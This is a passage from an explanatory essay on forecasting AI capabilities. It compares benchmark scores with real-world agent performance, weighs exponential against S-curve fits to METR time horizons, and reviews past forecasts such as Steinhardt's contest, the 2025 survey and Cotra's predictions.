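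The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to make an experiment work when the underlying idea is wrong, or to fix a problem in a system the agent cannot access. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so it needs odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If each doubling of task length halves the odds, as in the earlier example of METR's formula, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 4 and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon.

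Classifier errors have a similar effect, since they count some successes as failures even on the easiest tasks. Other biases make the agents look better. Researchers probably delegate few tasks that they expect an agent to fail, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of the agents' output at OpenAI.

METR had already warned that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because the tasks it tests AI on are tidier than most work. Naam's critique is therefore a stronger objection to extrapolating METR's chart to all research work than to the chart itself.

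### The level and the growth rate

There is strong evidence that test scores overstate the *level* of unsupervised real-world performance. Maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that passed their tests, no model met Epoch's standard for an employee, and OpenAI's agents fail at most tasks of a few hours unless someone steps in. These comparisons have different weaknesses, but they all support the same conclusion. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the factor of 33 applies to one definition of success, at one level of reliability, in one company.

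The evidence on *growth* is weaker but more favourable to benchmarks. In seven months, success rates at OpenAI doubled on the shorter tasks (a 2.9-fold gain in odds) and nearly tripled on the longer ones (a 3.6-fold gain). Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's best public ECI score rose from 158.6 to 169, which implies a 2.3-fold gain in odds on WeirdML and an 8.9-fold gain on ARC-AGI. Progress on real tasks was within the range of progress on benchmarks.

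The comparison looks worse when it is made with time horizons. The implied 50% horizon at OpenAI grew 2.6-fold between March and October, doubling every five months, while METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the rise in the ECI should have produced 2.3 doublings, but the horizon doubled only 1.4 times. The implied 80% horizon grew by only three minutes, which supports Naam's claim that the gap is widening.

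But the 80% figures in the table are fragile, because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks far shorter than those at either point. If agents had completed 32% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, so worse performance would have looked like faster progress. Data on shorter tasks would make the estimate more reliable. On METR's own tasks, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so a real divergence between them at OpenAI would be important. It could mean that agents are improving at hard work while impossible requests, vague instructions and classifier errors limit the success rate on easy tasks.

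The mix of tasks also changes. OpenAI finds that researchers increasingly delegate longer, higher-level work. The success rates would understate the agents' improvement if tasks within each time range also became harder, and overstate it if researchers learned to choose suitable tasks and write clearer instructions. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research that found broad, gradual improvement across many workplace tasks, not only software. This supports the direction of the benchmark trends but not their exact speed.

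There may be no single correct rate of real-world progress to compare benchmark scores with. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a small increase in a benchmark score could mean a large increase in useful ability, or the reverse. For scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate would be transformative. For work that someone must otherwise check line by line, most of the benefit may arrive only when errors become rare. Epoch handed its chart-making task over to Fable 5.1 when the model could usually do it in one try, and a chart of average scores would show nothing special at that point.

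## Extrapolating the trend and checking past forecasts

To forecast from an index, a researcher extends the fitted line to a future date and reads off the score. This assumes that the line will keep its shape, that the causes of past progress will continue, and that the tests will still measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues mention that the causes could change if growth in training compute slows down or if AI speeds up AI research.

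Tests can also become less informative in ways that are harder to notice. In May 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos became the first model with an estimated time horizon above 16 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so the estimate depended mostly on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

### An exponential and the start of an S-curve

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so people often object that a rising trend is really the first half of an S-curve. The difficulty is that the two look the same at first. Let E be the value that exponential growth would reach by some date. An S-curve with a ceiling of L and the same early growth would reach:

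S-curve value = E / (1 + E / L)

The table shows a time horizon that starts at about 10 hours and doubles every four months, with and without a ceiling of 640 hours.

| Months | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 40 | 38 |
| 16 | 160 | 128 |
| 24 | 640 | 320 |
| 32 | 2,560 | 512 |
| 40 | 10,240 | 602 |

After 16 months the curves differ by a fifth, far less than the error in a typical horizon estimate. Growth on the S-curve starts to slow at its inflection point, after 24 months, when the curve is at half the exponential's value. GPT-5's original 95% interval ran from half its estimated horizon to double it, so one measurement like that could not distinguish the two curves even then. Data from the first year would fit a ceiling of 640 hours or 64,000 hours about equally well.

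### The S-curves of 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's original horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. METR had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

The two fits probably disagree partly because they count errors differently. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the total, while a 100% error on a 4-minute horizon adds only 16. Their curve therefore depends mainly on the last few models, whose horizons had been rising in roughly a straight line.

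The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was not fitted to minimise mean squared error. Their own results also show that the error depends heavily on the fitting method. They used a different method to fit a more flexible exponential model, and its error was 2,875, over eight times that of METR's simple curve, even though the flexible model includes that curve as a special case.

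Their second proposal gives a reason to expect a plateau. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying model, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through problems in writing. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. When one technology levels off, the next can keep the total growing. In the fit, the inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the horizon would then level off.

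Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this argument for any number of equal technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced. With three technologies, the growth rate on a logarithmic scale falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to almost zero. So growth should slow well before the plateau, but METR's measured doubling times became shorter after 2023. The fitted version can allow for a speed-up because its reasoning term applies only to reasoning models.

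The simple S-curve failed quickly. Its supposed inflection point fell between the releases of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which had horizons of 94 and 138 minutes. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling must have been a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, exceeded that ceiling with an original estimate of 4.8 hours. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours.

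The two-technology version stayed accurate for longer, since its forecast matched METR's trend until July 2026. That trend implied a time horizon of at most about 11 hours by then, and the forecast curve could perhaps double before levelling off. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, well above even double that, although it comes from a new set of tasks.

Ge and colleagues offered a plausible alternative rather than a definitive forecast. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the same aim, but the claim in its full title, that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, is bolder.

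### How long trends last

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply from May 2026, accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but objects to assuming that the current one will do so now. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to slow, but both trends continued. The reply also describes how the airspeed record stopped rising. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each raised the record until the technology reached its limit, and after ramjets nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. This account is close to Ge and colleagues' argument. The two sides mostly disagree about when the current technology will reach its limit and whether another will follow.

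For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, the reply suggests Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. One version gives this formula:

chance of lasting another s years = age / (age + s)

If AI's current trend began in 2019 and is seven years old, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The estimate depends on which trend we choose. The steeper trend for reasoning models began in September 2024, and the same formula gives it nearly a 50% chance of ending within two years. A trend can also end because progress speeds up.

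Better statistics can't yet settle whether progress will level off. Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared eight curves by how well they predicted later data, which is the right kind of test, but none of the eight levelled off gradually. One was a line with a single bend, which could have turned downwards, and another was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The rest were straight or curved upwards. The study is therefore better evidence that progress had sped up than that it would not level off.

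### Forecasts of single benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his research group launched a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters on the Hypermind platform predicted the best scores in June of each year from 2022 to 2025, competing for $5,000 per question. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual best scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of image recognition under deliberate interference.

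The platform limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which explains part of the failure. But Steinhardt also paid a respected group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit. The score of 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's prediction for four years later, in 2026.

The MATH result came from one model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7%. Its developers published it on the day the forecasts were due to be scored. Had they published it a day later, the forecasts would have been too optimistic instead of much too pessimistic. The forecasters were wrong to expect gradual progress in either case, but judging a forecast by its accuracy on one date can exaggerate or hide the error.

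MATH was also close to the bottom of its S-curve in 2021, where past scores are little help in predicting when the steep part will begin. Forecasts for June 2023, made after Minerva, were more accurate. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Two results are a small sample, but both tests were by then in the range where recent scores are most informative.

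Another approach predicts scores from training compute instead of dates. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by fitting curves to smaller models and predicting the scores of models with ten times more compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks from the wider BIG-Bench.

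Averages are easier to predict because the errors on different tasks partly cancel out. If the errors on the 23 tasks in the original BIG-Bench Hard were independent and typically 18 points each, the error of the average would be 18 / √23, or 3.8 points. The actual error of 6 points suggests that some errors affected many tasks at once, though the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

Later research explains why single tasks are hard to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how, as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and declines on still others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes in the set-up could completely change the trend.

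More detailed inputs can make forecasts more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network to predict task scores from a model's error on each token instead of its average error. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, 44% less than those from the usual logistic curves. The method is useful to a developer, who has the token-level data, but not to an outsider forecasting another company's next model.

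### The 2025 survey

By 2025 forecasters were predicting benchmark scores much more accurately. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of that year. Most respondents had found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of its organiser, the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
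|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks, because soon after the survey opened OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who answered after that had a much easier task. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. Forecasting reported scores therefore partly involves predicting what companies will report.

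The same people were much worse at predicting revenue, so accurate benchmark forecasts evidently do not guarantee accurate forecasts of AI's effects. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. However, many of them assumed that revenue would grow at most threefold, which would have produced only $19 billion even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

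### Testing an index on its own past

Ho and colleagues tested their method by fitting a line to frontier models up to September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen the worst time to start the forecast, just before the first reasoning models, and every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

A rough check with current scores suggests the shortfall could easily have been large. The slope before April 2024 is 8.4 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Continuing at that pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 gives 139.5 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. A line through the five record-setting models in Epoch AI's data from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by only 2.3 points a year and gives 131 for the same month.

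A forecast from August 2025 would have been more accurate. A line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 reaches 167.6 on 9 November 2026, the release date of Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about 6 points higher. Epoch AI estimated the 14-point slope partly from models released after GPT-5, but the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5 give the same slope, so someone could have made this forecast at the time. Under ordinary regression assumptions, those six models give a 90% range of 162 to 174 for November 2026, which puts the actual score at the top of the range.

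An error of 6 points would have made a forecast in hours too low by a factor of about 2.7, because each 4.5 points doubles the predicted time horizon.

### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set a higher median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was about 40.

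The forecast was in doubt within two months. METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might already have passed 24 hours or might barely have improved on its predecessor. Cotra found the results on individual tasks more convincing. Of the suite's 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

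By November the longest measured time horizon was about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, which is near Cotra's original 80th percentile. It is 0.7 doublings above the January median and 1.3 below the March guess, so on this evidence the January forecast was closer. However, METR had changed its tasks, and Fable 5.2 has a higher capability score than Astra. Ho and colleagues' conversion formula gives Fable 5.2 a horizon of about 124 hours, so the March guess may still prove right.

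Cotra also forecast an ECI of 169 for the end of 2026, by adding a year's growth of about 15 points to the existing record of 154. Fable 5.2 beat that forecast by five points, seven weeks before the end of the year. In both cases, extrapolating the simple trend gave a sensible but somewhat low forecast, as it had for Ho and colleagues. Cotra's two errors are not independent, because the forecasts covered the same year and many of the same models.

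### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues extended their trend line three years from October 2025. At 0.55 capability units a year, models should gain 1.65 units, or three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They forecast a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, equal to an ECI of about 192. Adding 1.65 to GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 4.3, while adding the 1.8 gain stated in their chart's caption gives 4.45.

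They also expressed the forecast as a time horizon of "17 weeks". Their formula gives:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × 4.4 − 4.58) ≈ 115,000 minutes ≈ 1,900 hours

This doesn't equal 17 weeks of either obvious kind.

| Kind of week | 17 weeks in hours | 1,900 hours in weeks | Score that would give 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours of work | 680 | 48 | 4.1 |
| 168 hours, day and night | 2,856 | 11 | 4.5 |

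A score of 4.5 is closer to the forecast than 4.1, so Ho and colleagues probably divided by 168, the total number of hours in a week, and started from a slightly higher, unrounded score. But METR's horizons measure working time. At 40 hours a week, 1,900 hours is about 48 weeks, or roughly a year of one person's work. A reader who takes "17 weeks" to mean four months of full-time work would underestimate the forecast almost threefold.

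The published 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks is also puzzling because it is nearly symmetric, extending about 14 weeks below the central figure and 13 above it. Uncertainty about the slope should make the interval extend further above the central figure than below it, because the formula turns equal steps in capability into equal multiples of time. With the published slopes of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, the formula gives a horizon of 640 to 7,300 hours, or 16 to about 180 working weeks. The published interval must therefore come from some other calculation.

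### What the intervals leave out

The slope is only one source of uncertainty. The table shows how the 2028 forecast responds to other changes, made one at a time.

| Change | Horizon in October 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,900 hours |
| Slope anywhere in its 95% interval | 640 to 7,300 hours |
| Conversion to hours 10% flatter or steeper above GPT-5's level | 1,000 to 3,700 hours |
| Progress at half or double speed from October 2026 | 250 to 111,000 hours |

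The range for the slope assumes that one straight line describes the whole period. More models along that line would narrow the range but do little to show whether the line will bend next year, which matters far more. At double speed, the horizon would exceed fifty years of one person's work by October 2028, but that figure mostly reflects how quickly the formula magnifies a modest change.

The published intervals cover different parts of this uncertainty. The range of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year covers uncertainty about the slope. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record, 164 to 174 in November 2026, adds the scatter of individual models around the line. Neither allows for a change of slope. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 covers only the uncertainty in measuring a model that already existed, so it isn't a forecast. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours was a judgement, so it could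 allow for a change of slope, but it covered only the middle 60% of Cotra's probability distribution.

None of these intervals includes uncertainty about what a future score would mean in practice. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a particular population of tasks, and nobody has assembled a population of tasks that take people a year. The forecast in capability units is much easier to check, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks without timing how long people take to complete them.

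The time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In March 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the horizon for easily checked software projects far above the one METR estimated for its own tasks. A forecast of a 1,900-hour horizon could therefore come true for one kind of software work long before it does for another.

Cotra doubts that hours will remain a useful unit at that length, because a year-long project nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If projects could be divided perfectly, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could handle a software project of any size, and their time horizon would jump from two weeks to unlimited without a matching increase in ability. Cotra expects division to work only partly, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month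 task.
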